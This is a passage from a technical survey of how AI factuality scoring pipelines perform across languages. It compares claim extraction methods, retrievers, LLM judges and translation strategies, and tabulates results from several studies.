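| What the extractor does | Supported claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts all eight claims correctly | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
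| Changes "grew up in Perth" to "was born in Perth" | 4 of 8 | 50.0% |
| Drops the year from "graduated in 1943" | 6 of 8 | 75.0% |
| Leaves out the claim that she ran the garden | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| Leaves out the claim about the moss | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| Keeps "a Scottish botanist who grew up in Perth" as one claim | 3 of 6 | 50.0% |
| Lists "Pellworth was a botanist" twice | 6 of 9 | 66.7% |

An ungrounded claim usually lowers the score, because the source is unlikely to support something the extractor made up. This penalizes the tested model for an error it didn't make. A missing detail usually raises the score, because a vaguer claim is easier to support. In the example, dropping the year hides the biography's only demonstrable mistake. When the extractor omits a whole claim, the score falls if the claim was supported and rises if it wasn't.

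Extraction errors can therefore cancel out too. In Vu and colleagues' table, GPT-4 left out information more often than it made up claims in all three languages. This may have made its scores slightly too high, but the study counted errors without measuring their effect on the scores.

### Five methods in four languages

CLAW-4L-CX is a more recent test set that Song, Chen and colleagues built from their paired Wikipedia biographies. It has 300 sentences in English and 100 each in French, Chinese and Azerbaijani. The researchers chose the sentences so that, in each language, equal numbers contained one, two, three, and four or more claims. Three people listed each sentence's claims in English, with native speakers working on the non-English sentences.

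The researchers then ran five extraction methods on the same model, GPT-5.1. They changed each method's prompts so that it returned claims in English, whatever the language of the sentence. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of extracted claims that match a human claim with the share of human claims that the extractor found. Two claims matched only if a second model judged that they had the same content.

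| Method | English | French | Chinese | Azerbaijani | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnDScore | 11.6 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| FActScore | 27.8 | 35.2 | 26.3 | 39.5 | 32.2 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 43.7 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| VeriScore | 46.9 | 52.9 | 42.9 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| Claimify | 72.4 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 71.2 |

The choice of method matters much more than the language. The methods' averages span more than 54 points, while no single method varies by more than about 13 points between languages. Azerbaijani, the language with the fewest resources, has the lowest score with Claimify but the highest with three of the other methods.

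Song, Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order of the steps. DnDScore splits a sentence first and then adds context to each piece, which can copy the same details into several overlapping claims. Claimify first filters out uncheckable material, works out what pronouns and partial names refer to, and then splits the sentence. FActScore doesn't add context because its judge is already given the name of the biography's subject. Its low score here therefore doesn't mean that its factuality scores are equally inaccurate.

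The comparison favours Claimify, however, because the annotators made their lists by correcting drafts that GPT-5.1 had produced with a pipeline adapted from Claimify. They probably kept some of its wording and its way of dividing sentences. The finding about method and language doesn't depend on Claimify alone, since the other four averages still span almost 33 points. The gaps shrink when partial matches are counted, with averages ranging from 44.4 for DnDScore to 73.7 for Claimify.

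Claimify's lower score in Azerbaijani is also hard to interpret because the annotators' own lists agreed least in that language, with an exact-match F1 of 73.9, compared with 80.3 in English and 85.7 in French. Some of Claimify's apparent errors may be cases where people disagree.

Replacing GPT-5.1 with a smaller open model lowered scores more than changing the language did. With Claimify's prompts, Mistral Small scored 45.7 in Chinese, 26 points below GPT-5.1. Qwen3.6-27B was the best open model in Azerbaijani, where it scored 59.9, compared with 55.3 in English.

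Every method returned English claims, so the test measures extraction and translation together. It doesn't show how well GPT-5.1 would write Azerbaijani claims for checking against an Azerbaijani source. An extractor can also give each claim in the original language with an English translation, as the prompt in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) specifies.

### Splitting text by rules

Extracting claims with a large model takes time and money. Song, Chen and colleagues spent about $300 and ten hours on their 300 pairs of biographies. Running the same prompt again may also produce a different list of claims. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems in *MUCH* with a program that splits text by fixed rules. They designed it for real-time warnings about doubtful parts of an answer, where a second large model would be too slow.

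The program compares each word with a list of punctuation marks and stopwords (common words such as "the", "from" and "and"). It starts a new segment after each full stop and at each match, or at the first match if several come in a row. Segmenting the whole dataset took 6 seconds, or 0.2% of the time the models took to write the answers.

These rules split "She ran the Kelbrae botanic garden from 1958 to 1974" into "She ran", "the Kelbrae botanic garden", "from 1958" and "to 1974". The program only cuts the original text, so it can't add or lose anything. But it doesn't replace "she" with a name, and nobody could check "to 1974" without the rest of the sentence. Its segments are therefore not atomic claims in FActScore's sense, and a judge would need to see the whole answer to label them.

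The MUCH dataset contains 4,873 short answers in English, French, Spanish and German, divided into 20,751 segments. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 labelled each segment using a Wikipedia page. Dentan and colleagues kept only the answers where the two models agreed on every segment, which removed 39% of the segments. The discarded answers were longer on average, so the dataset underrepresents the answers that are hardest to label.

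The researchers limited the program to four languages with similar stopwords and punctuation so that it could handle them all without first detecting the language. They expect it to adapt easily to other languages of this kind but haven't tested it on any. They think adding Chinese, Arabic or Russian would make the program more complex. Thai doesn't use full stops to mark the ends of sentences.

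## How well retrievers and judges work in other languages

Even when the list of claims is correct, the retriever and the judge can each introduce errors. If the retriever misses the right passage, the score usually drops because the judge has no evidence to support the claim. Errors by the judge can make the score too high or too low, and the direction can vary with both the model and the language.

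### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. The standard formula is BM25. If a claim says that Ruth Pellworth "headed" the botanic garden and her page says that she "ran" it, the verb doesn't help BM25 find the passage.

Embedding search can match the two verbs. A model turns the claim and each passage into vectors (long lists of numbers), and the retriever picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the claim's. For a claim vector **c** and a passage vector **p**, the usual measure is

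similarity = (**c** · **p**) / (‖**c**‖ × ‖**p**‖)

This only works if the embedding model has learned the language well enough to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors.

Vu and colleagues compared BM25 with two multilingual embedding models. They translated the English FActScore claims and the matching Wikipedia pages into eight other languages with Google Translate, and each retriever then picked five passages per claim. The table gives recall, the percentage of relevant passages that the retriever found, for seven of the nine languages.

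| Language | Embedding model DistilUSE | Embedding model MiniLM | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.7 | 65.8 | 67.0 |
| Spanish | 66.1 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| Vietnamese | 65.4 | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Chinese | 64.7 | 63.8 | 59.3 |
| Arabic | 63.4 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Hindi | 61.5 | 61.4 | 64.7 |
| Bengali | 51.2 | 54.7 | 61.8 |

DistilUSE scored 16.5 points lower in Bengali than in English, while BM25 scored only 5.2 points lower. BM25 did worst in Chinese, a high-resource language, possibly because written Chinese has no spaces between words. Every language had the same pages, so missing coverage can't explain these differences, but poor machine translation might, especially in Bengali.

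A weak retriever also does less harm when the page is short. In the tests on native-language biographies, the eight passages given to the Gemini judge made up more than half of an average Bengali page. Out of 60 disagreements per language between this judge and native speakers, failed searches caused 18 in Spanish, where pages are longer, but only 8 in Bengali and 7 in Arabic. In one Arabic case, the page gave the 222 million euro fee for the footballer Neymar's 2017 transfer, but the retriever didn't pick that passage.

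### Searching in ten African languages

In *AfrIFact*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested newer embedding models on more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Twi and Wolof. Annotators wrote the health claims in English from 93 World Health Organization documents, and translators put both the claims and the documents into the other languages. Native speakers wrote the culture and news claims from Wikipedia and news articles in their own language.

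Azime and colleagues scored the retrievers with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. These are the scores for multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the best embedding model on the culture and news claims.

| What the retriever had to find | English claims | African-language average |
|---|---|---|
| The culture or news document in the claim's language | 0.735 | 0.532 |
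| The health document in the claim's language | 0.614 | 0.421 |
| The health document in all 11 languages | 0.229 | 0.113 |

Azime and colleagues conclude that health documents are harder to find than culture and news documents. Their main comparison exaggerates the difference, because it requires the retriever to find health documents in every language but culture and news documents in only one. When the requirement is the same for both groups, the African-language average is still 0.111 lower for health. The English score is lower by a similar amount, 0.121, so the health material seems to be harder in general.

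The last row matters for any pipeline that searches sources in several languages, because the retriever found a good share of the documents in the claim's own language but rarely ranked the translations near the top. AfriE5, an embedding model adapted to African languages, did better at this, averaging 0.222 across African languages.

A second test is closer to FActScore's retrieval step, because the retriever had the right document and only needed to find the sentences that show whether the claim is true. The score is nDCG@3, which covers the first three results.

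| Retriever | Health: English | Health: African average | Culture and news: English | Culture and news: African average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.781 | 0.381 | 0.751 | 0.542 |
| AfriE5 | 0.742 | 0.407 | 0.701 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.785 | 0.370 | 0.759 | 0.508 |

BM25 had the best average score across the African languages on claims about culture and news, and the large Qwen model's size helped little. Scores varied widely between languages, however. On these claims, BM25 scored 0.796 in Shona, higher than in English, and 0.346 in Yorùbá.

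The health comparison is cleaner because it uses translations of the same claims and documents in each language. Some of the gap may still come from the labels. Azime and colleagues marked the relevant sentences in English and copied the marks to the matching sentences in each translation. Native speakers checked the results, but any remaining mismatch would lower the retriever's score.

### Judges that err in opposite directions

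Vu and colleagues had four models judge the same claims from biographies written by Gemini Pro, using passages from the same native-language Wikipedia pages. The first row of the table gives the score native speakers reached using one page.

| Judge | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 75.3% | 60.9% | 57.8% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.7% | 69.2% | 59.1% |
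| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 63.3% | 56.4% | 43.8% |

GPT-4's scores were too high in every language, most of all in Bengali (by 16.2 points), while Gemini Pro's were too low in every language. GPT-3.5's scores were close to correct only in Bengali, and Mistral's only in Spanish and Arabic, so no single correction would work for all four models. Scoring the same Bengali biographies with GPT-4 instead of Gemini Pro would raise the score by 30 points.

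The reasons for the errors also differed. The next table covers 180 disagreements with native speakers for each of these two judges.

| Cause of the disagreement | GPT-4 as judge | Gemini Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a claim that the page lacks but another source confirms | 100 | 35 |
| Accepted a claim that neither the page nor another source confirms | 23 | 6 |
| Missed or misread evidence in the passages | 9 | 33 |
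| The retriever missed the passage | 9 | 33 |
| The evidence was in a table that the software had dropped | 8 | 32 |
| The claim was debatable | 9 | 18 |
| Other | 22 | 23 |

GPT-4 erred mostly by relying on its own memory to accept claims. It did so more often where the pages had less information. Claims that were true but missing from the page made up 29 of the 60 disagreements in Spanish and 40 in Bengali. Gemini Pro relied more on the passages, so failed searches and missing tables affected it more. It also missed plain evidence, such as the footballer Rodrygo's date of birth, which was in the Spanish passages it received.

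GPT-4's reliance on its own knowledge is an error if the score measures support in a named source, as FActScore does. But against labels that people made using the whole web, GPT-4 labelled about 86% of the claims correctly in all three languages, compared with Gemini Pro's 74% in Spanish, 78% in Arabic and 61% in Bengali. GPT-4's knowledge made up for some of what the Bengali pages lacked.

When GPT-4 judged the Arabic biographies from memory, without any passages, its share of correct labels fell from 85.9% to 75.3%. It gave the biographies a factuality score of 87.3%, although people using the web had given them only about 70%. Readers also cannot inspect the model's memory as they could a reference page.

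### How two kinds of error can give a believable score

Let *t* be the share of claims that are true, *a* the share of true claims that the pipeline accepts and *b* the share of false claims that it accepts. Then

measured score = *t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b*

The two kinds of error cancel out exactly when the share of false negatives, *t*(1 − *a*), equals the share of false positives, (1 − *t*)*b*.

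Pellworth's Bengali biography shows how this can happen. The web supports six of its eight claims, so the correct score is 75%. Her Bengali page supports only three of them. Suppose the judge accepts those three and, from memory, the claim that she grew up in Perth. It also accepts the wrong graduation year and the praise for her work because they sound plausible, but it rejects the dates at the garden and the moss. It has accepted six of the eight claims, so the score is still 75%, but half the labels are wrong.

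GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in Arabic. Using Wikipedia passages, it gave Gemini Pro's biographies a score within about 2 points of the one from people using the web, although 14% of its labels were wrong.

This kind of balance doesn't carry over from one tested model to another. Take a pipeline that accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones:

| Claims that are true | Measured score | Error |
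|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 16 points too high |
| 67% | 67% | None |
| 90% | 76% | 14 points too low |

A researcher who validated this pipeline on a model with 67% true claims would think the pipeline was accurate, but it would understate the lead of a better model. The researcher could find the problem by comparing the pipeline's individual labels with human labels, separately for true and false claims and in each language.

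### The language of the judge's instructions

A prompt for checking a Bengali claim often puts English instructions around the claim and passages in Bengali. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, tested how much the language of each part matters. They had each model assess its own short answers without a source. Their measure, P(True), is based on how much more likely the model is to reply "True" than "False" when asked whether the answer is correct.

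Yeom and colleagues used ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of 960 questions in an experiment covering six languages (English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi). They separately varied the languages of the question, the requested answer and the checking instruction, which produced about 1 million answers and 6.2 million checks. Each answer stayed the same when the language of the checking instruction changed, so any difference came from the check.

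Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Changing the instruction's language shifted this error by up to 0.04, which is modest next to the overall error of 0.27 to 0.37. French instructions gave the lowest error on all three question sets, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest. Individual verdicts could change completely. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 with English or French instructions and below 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones.

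Right answers were slightly easier to tell from wrong ones on two of the three question sets when the answers were in the same language as the question or the instruction, but calibration didn't improve.

The study used a separate judge, M-Prometheus-14B, to compare the answers with reference answers. To check the judge's scoring, the researchers rated 972 of the answers themselves. They agreed with the judge on 80.3% of those they could rate. But on multiple-choice questions, the judge marked 66.0% of the answers correct, while the researchers marked 37.9% correct. The judge accepted 55 answers in which the model had chosen the wrong option.

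Yeom and colleagues therefore scored the multiple-choice questions by comparing the chosen option with the correct one. Accuracy was 19.8 points higher for English questions than for Hindi ones. With the judge's labels, the gap would have been 3.8 points. The true gap may be smaller than 19.8 points, because the reviewers found serious translation defects in many of the Hindi questions they checked.

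On one set of free-text questions, the judge erred in the opposite direction, marking 14 percentage points fewer Hindi answers correct than the reviewers did. It showed no such difference in English. These figures come from about 50 answers per language, but they suggest that the same judge can hide a language gap in one task and exaggerate it in another.

### Rejecting false claims

A judge that does well on true claims may still be bad at spotting false ones. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. Some replacements were random and others were plausible. In "Pellworth was a botanist", for example, replacing "botanist" with "chemist" would be plausible, and replacing it with the name of a river would be random.

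Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a total of 20,000 statements in eight languages. Five models labelled each one true or false from memory, with instructions in English. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better in Korean than in German on true statements, but far worse on plausible false ones.

| Llama 3.1 8B's correct labels | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| False statements with a plausible new subject | 55.6% | 29.4% |
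| False statements with a plausible new object | 58.0% | 29.8% |

A test with only true statements would not have revealed this weakness. By the formula above, if 80% of an answer's claims were true and the false ones resembled the false test statements with a plausible new subject, Llama's labels would give a factuality score of about 77% in German and 85% in Korean. The Korean answer would look better because the judge accepts more false claims in Korean.

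Mistral Nemo was similarly weak in Japanese. It rejected 53.0% of the false statements with a plausible new subject, compared with 74.3% in the European languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such drop. Having written the statements may have helped it, but that is less likely to explain why its results were stable across languages.

The Qwen3 models also looked stable on false statements, but Park and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-14B tended to answer "false" whatever the statement was. It correctly labelled only 21.6% of the true Korean statements and 24.5% of the true Japanese ones. Used as a judge, such a model would mark many true claims as false.

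Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese, so the result reflects the choice of an unsuitable judge more than it reflects those languages. It also measures the judge's memory, and giving the judge passages from a good source would probably help.

### Checking without retrieval in 25 languages

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, give a rough idea of how much a source helps. They compared 18 ways of checking claims from a model's knowledge alone. Some ask the model for a verdict, some use the probabilities it assigns to words, and others train a small classifier on its internal activity. Their method, INTRA, combines signals from the model's middle layers.

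One of their nine test sets was X-Fact, from which they used 1,131 claims made by people in 25 languages. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 50%. AVeriTeC, a set of real-world English claims, is the most useful comparison because several of the other sets contain simple template sentences about cities or companies.

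| Method | AVeriTeC (English) | X-Fact (25 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 76.7 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no search | 62.9 | 51.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with web search | 74.4 | 73.3 |
| INTRA on Llama 3.1 8B, no search | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Llama was barely better than guessing on the multilingual claims without search. With search results, it did almost as well as on the English claims and beat the much larger GPT-4.1. The English and multilingual sets contain different claims, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of Llama's weakness on the multilingual claims came from missing knowledge that a search could supply.

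Models also often declined to judge claims in other languages. In tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, up to 58% of replies were refusals or something similar. Only five languages had enough claims for separate analysis, and the best method differed among them. For example, INTRA came first in Georgian, while a simple measure of how predictable the text was to the model came first in Tamil.

### Several judges for Chinese answers

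Using several judges may guard against one model's bias. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets up a debate among three copies of a model with different roles, such as critic or scientist. Each can search the web before giving a verdict. They then discuss the claim in a second round, and the majority decides.

The researchers tested the system with GPT-4o on 125 Chinese claims. Its F1 score was 0.86 for true claims and 0.71 for false ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.68 for SAFE, which uses a single judge. These differences are too small to show that debate helps in Chinese. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that 90% of the accepted claims were true, but its recall figures and its counts of 70 true and 55 false claims imply about 82%.

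A version that stopped early when all three judges agreed scored only 0.64 on false claims. Ning and colleagues found that the judges sometimes agreed on a wrong verdict in the first round and then had no chance to correct it. Copies of one model are likely to share gaps in their knowledge of a language, so their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

Ning and colleagues went on to score long Chinese answers from nine models, using LongHalluQA, a set of 2,746 questions they built on topics such as Chinese culture and natural science. Models from Chinese developers did better on the Chinese questions, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The scoring gave more weight to claims that appeared in several strong models' answers. This addresses FActScore's equal weighting of claims, but it also favours whatever those models tend to mention.

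### Which weaknesses newer judges still have

AfrIFact also tested judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is much newer than the models in the 2024 study. Each judge read a claim with the whole document and chose between "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information". In one version of the test, the prompt also pointed out the relevant sentences.

Some of the worst results came from models that failed to follow the instructions. AfriqueQwen-14B, an open model adapted to African languages, averaged 34% on the health claims when the prompt pointed out the evidence, about what guessing would give. It scored exactly 33.24% in six languages, including English, which suggests that it gave nearly every claim the same label. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its African-language average to 77% and its English score to 92%. Fine-tuning on a small training set helped less, raising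 the average to 60%.

GPT-5.2 didn't need examples. The table gives its accuracy without them and without the relevant sentences pointed out.

| Claims | English | African average | Lowest African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 88.3% | 82.5% | 77.4% (Wolof) |
| Culture and news | 97.5% | 79.6% | 69.2% (Zulu) |

The near-total failure of some small models and the sharp drop that Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo showed in Korean and Japanese are therefore avoidable. A judge that can read a whole page doesn't need a retriever to pick passages from it, though it still needs one to search the web or a large collection. A better judge won't help if the software drops tables before passing the page to the judge.

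It is less clear whether newer judges still answer from memory when they have a source. Pointing out the relevant sentences lowered GPT-5.2's African-language average on health claims from 82.5% to 78.6%. Such hints had small or inconsistent effects across models, which Azime and colleagues take as a sign that models often rely on their own knowledge. But the judge had the full document with or without the hints, so the comparison can't show whether it answered from memory or from the document.

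The gap between languages has narrowed, but GPT-5.2 still scored almost 11 points lower in Wolof than in English on the same health claims. The larger gap in culture and news is harder to interpret because the claims differ from one language to another. GPT-5.2 scored 91.5% in Twi but 71.2% in Swahili, which has far more text online, so some of the differences probably come from the claims or their labels.

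## Translating into English or checking in the original language

Retrievers and judges often work better in English than in other languages, so an obvious fix is to translate an answer into English and score the translation. The alternative to this translate-then-check approach is in-language checking, which extracts claims, retrieves evidence and judges the claims in the language of the answer. Some designs translate only part of the material.

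### Four designs and their errors

| What the pipeline translates | What the judge compares | Where errors arise |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | Claims extracted from the translation, and an English source | Translation of the answer; local subjects with no English article |
| Only the extracted claims | Translated claims and an English source | Extraction in the original language; translation of claims out of context; local subjects with no English article |
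| The reference source, plus the answer or its claims | Translated claims and a translated source | Translation on both sides; gaps in the original source |
| Nothing | Claims and source in the original language | Weaker extractors, retrievers and judges; gaps in the original source |

Translating Ruth Pellworth's biography from Bengali into English can change her gender. Bengali uses the same pronouns for men and women, so the translator has to infer from context whether to write "he" or "she". Her first name helps when the translator has the whole biography, but a translator given only the claim "she ran the garden" may write "he". However, a mistake in translating the whole biography can affect more claims, because every later sentence may repeat it.

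Her surname also passes from Latin letters into Bengali script and back, and may return as "Pelwarth", which a keyword search wouldn't match. Some countries count years differently. A Thai text may give 1943 as 2486, and a translator that copies the number creates a false claim. Translation can also make a claim stronger than the original, for example by turning "is believed to have discovered a moss" into "discovered a moss". Local terms can be mistranslated too. An *upazila* in Bangladesh is part of a district, so translating the word as "district" could make a correct claim about someone's office look wrong.

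Some of these errors do less harm when the same software translates both the answer and the source. If both translations use "district", the claim still matches. If the source is instead an English Wikipedia article, it would probably have the correct term, and the judge might reject the claim.

### The case for translating the answer

Shafayat and colleagues' Multi-FAct translates whole answers. The pipeline has a model write a biography in one of nine languages, using prompts checked by native speakers. GPT-3.5 translates the non-English biographies into English. Mistral 7B, a small open model, then splits each translation into claims and checks them against the person's English Wikipedia article. A second model, NPM, helps with the verdict by estimating how well the article's text predicts the words in the claim.

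They worked in English so that all biographies would be checked against the same source, and a Bengali biography wouldn't lose points just because the Bengali article is shorter. They also chose English because the retrieval software and NPM worked best in it, and NPM had no equivalent in the other languages. They rejected Google Translate because, in early trials, it didn't keep a person's gender consistent within a text.

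Checking answers in different languages against the same source removes only part of the coverage problem. If a model's Bengali answer mentions a local school and its English answer doesn't, the English article may cover one answer more fully than the other.

To test the effect of translation, Shafayat and colleagues started with English biographies that Min and colleagues' fact-checkers had already labelled. GPT-4 translated them into eight languages, and Multi-FAct translated them back into English and scored them. If translation preserves the facts, the scores should still match the human scores.

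| Language of the text | Correlation with human scores | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 0.84 | 1.4 points too high |
| German | 0.83 | 0.7 points too high |
| French | 0.80 | 0.4 points too high |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 1.4 points too high |
| Swahili | 0.81 | 1.5 points too high |
| Arabic | 0.82 | 2.1 points too low |
| Chinese | 0.81 | 4.0 points too low |
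| Korean | 0.80 | 0.9 points too low |
| Bengali | 0.84 | 2.7 points too low |

The correlation stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 in all eight languages, so translation had little effect on how the pipeline ranked biographies. The averages were also close to the human scores. Scores for individual biographies were much less reliable. Their errors had a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points in every language, including English. Multi-FAct is therefore better suited to averaging scores over many answers than to judging a single answer.

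The test is easier than real use because the texts began as English biographies, so they contained what a model writes in English. A Bengali text that GPT-4 has translated from English may also be easier to translate back than one written in Bengali from the start, because it is less likely to contain local job titles, idioms or sentences whose subject the reader has to infer.

Everyone in the test also had an English Wikipedia article. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that many local politicians and other regional subjects have none, so they tried pooling other Wikipedia editions. The experiment supports translation for well-documented people, but it doesn't measure how well the method works for, say, a mayor described only in Bengali sources.

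### What happened with native texts

For biographies that models had written directly in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali, Vu and colleagues used Google Translate to turn both the extracted claims and the native-language Wikipedia pages into English. Because the translated pages kept the same content, any change in accuracy came from the language and not from a richer source.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with native speakers who had used the whole web. The figures are for Gemini Pro's biographies, before and after translation.

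| Judge | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.2% → 84.9% | 85.9% → 84.1% | 86.0% → 84.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 74.3% → 69.0% | 77.9% → 76.3% | 60.6% → 67.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% → 81.7% | 79.5% → 82.6% | 65.2% → 79.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.9% → 78.2% | 73.4% → 81.6% | 55.6% → 73.3% |

Translating into English made the weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, much more accurate in Bengali and helped them less in Arabic. It made GPT-4 slightly less accurate in Arabic, Bengali and Spanish. On biographies written by GPT-4, though, the GPT-4 judge gained 2.7 points of accuracy in Spanish and lost 4.5 in Bengali. A judge that already reads a language well has little to gain from translation, which can lose details.

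Translating the Bengali claims into English helped even when GPT-3.5 had no Wikipedia page to read, so better reading doesn't explain all of the improvement. Without a page, GPT-3.5 labelled 71.5% of the claims correctly in Bengali and 80.2% after translation. Adding a page to the translated claims made little difference. English wording apparently made it easier for GPT-3.5 to use what it had learned in training.

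Translation seems to help Gemini Pro in Bengali mainly by improving retrieval, since it made almost no difference when the model judged claims without retrieved passages. Vu and colleagues also compared translating before and after the search for passages, this time using human labels based on one Wikipedia page. Gemini Pro's accuracy in judging its own Bengali biographies was 71.9% without translation, 79.5% with translation before the search, and 70.3% with translation after it. Translating only the retrieved passages can't recover a relevant passage that the search missed.

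Translation also raised the factuality scores that the weaker judges gave. GPT-3.5's score for Gemini Pro's Bengali biographies rose from 59.1% to 73.0%. People gave these biographies 58% when they checked against one Wikipedia page and 82% when they used the web, so translation moved GPT-3.5's score further from the first figure and closer to the second. In Arabic, its score rose from 69.2% to 74.3%, which was too high compared with either human score.

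Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, tested the opposite approach, checking in Chinese. They translated the claims and reference pages from the English FActScore data into Chinese and ran the pipeline on the translations, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B as judge. The pipeline gave a factual precision of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human labels. Missing coverage can't explain the gap, because the Chinese pages had the same content as the English ones. The gap may come from poor translation, the Chinese retrieval or the judge, but we can't separate these causes without a score from the same judge in English.

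In the same study, GPT-5's English answers about natural disasters scored 66% when checked against one Wikipedia page each and 63% when the pipeline could also use pages from a Wikipedia search. The same change lowered the score of its Chinese answers from 40% to 18%. The judge still received only five paragraphs per claim, so irrelevant paragraphs could replace useful ones. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that poor ranking of Chinese passages caused the drop. Checking in the original language can therefore be very inaccurate even when the source contains the evidence.

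### Evidence from public fact-checking

Most other tests of translation use claims from news and social media that professional fact-checkers have investigated. These claims are useful for comparing judges, but they differ from the claims in long answers. Each one already stands alone, so the tests leave out extraction. Many are false, and the evidence for a claim is often an article written to settle it.

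In *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 without additional context judged claims better when they were translated into English, in every language except Thai. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), translation helped most with low-resource languages, non-Latin scripts and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while larger models worked reliably in the original language. The 2025 paper tested how well models matched claims with existing fact-checks, not how well they judged whether claims were true.

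Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, tested two small models on 190 claims per language from EuroVerdict, a collection of European fact-checks. For each claim, the models read the matching fact-checking article, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed sentences that gave away the verdict. GPT-4o-mini also translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

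| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Llama improved a lot and Qwen only modestly. But none of the claims in these languages was labeled "supported", and most were labeled "refuted". The study therefore can't show whether translation makes a judge better at accepting true claims, and a judge that always answered "refuted" would score very well. Shah also doesn't say whether the evidence was in English when the claims were. The scoring is unclear too. The paper says that accuracy covers only refuted claims, but 70.5% of the 190 German claims is 134, and only 109 German claims are refuted.

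Shah also damaged the evidence in several ways and measured the effect on the verdicts. In the milder version of the test, replacing some sentences with unrelated ones lowered Llama's accuracy in German from 70.5% to 66.8%, while altering details in the most relevant sentences lowered it to 30.5%. These results suggest that translation errors matter most when they change important details. A translator that changes a name or date in the reference source could have a similar effect, even if the rest of the translation is good.

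In *SEEK*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) translated both the claims and the evidence. Their system divides web pages where the topic changes, using embeddings to compare the three sentences before each possible break with the three after it. It then gives the five most relevant chunks to a model trained to label claims. They tested it on X-Fact, the collection of claims in 25 languages, and on RU22Fact, which covers the war in Ukraine in four languages. The table gives three models' macro-F1, an average that counts rare labels as much as common ones.

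| Test claims | Original languages | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| X-Fact, familiar languages and websites | 0.64–0.67 | 0.65–0.66 |
| X-Fact, familiar languages, new websites | 0.39–0.41 | 0.39–0.41 |
| X-Fact, new languages and websites | 0.24–0.30 | 0.36–0.37 |
| RU22Fact | 0.89–0.90 | 0.89–0.90 |

Translation helped only with languages that the models hadn't seen during training for the task, such as Albanian, Bengali and Persian. This suggests that translation can make up for missing training data in a language but adds little once a model has been trained for the task in that language. However, Kumar and colleagues also replaced the multilingual retriever with an English one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation. The web pages could also include the fact-checker's conclusion, which translation may preserve even when it loses finer details.

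*FactNet* by Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) includes a comparison of two ways to train a judge, rather than ways to translate the text it checks. FactNet links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to passages in 316 Wikipedia editions. The researchers trained one judge on claims and evidence in ten high-resource languages, including English, Russian and Chinese. They trained another after machine-translating the same claims into each test language, such as Arabic, Hindi or Dutch.

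The judge trained without translation did better in all seven X-Fact languages that Shen and colleagues tested, with an average macro-F1 of 0.462 compared with 0.387. On a second collection, MultiClaim, the averages were 0.394 and 0.321. The better judge had no training examples in the test languages, so training on imperfect translations into the test language worked less well than training on good examples in other languages. Shen and colleagues generated the original claims from templates, so "native" text is a loose description of them. They also translated from high-resource languages, so the result isn't direct evidence against translating answers into English.

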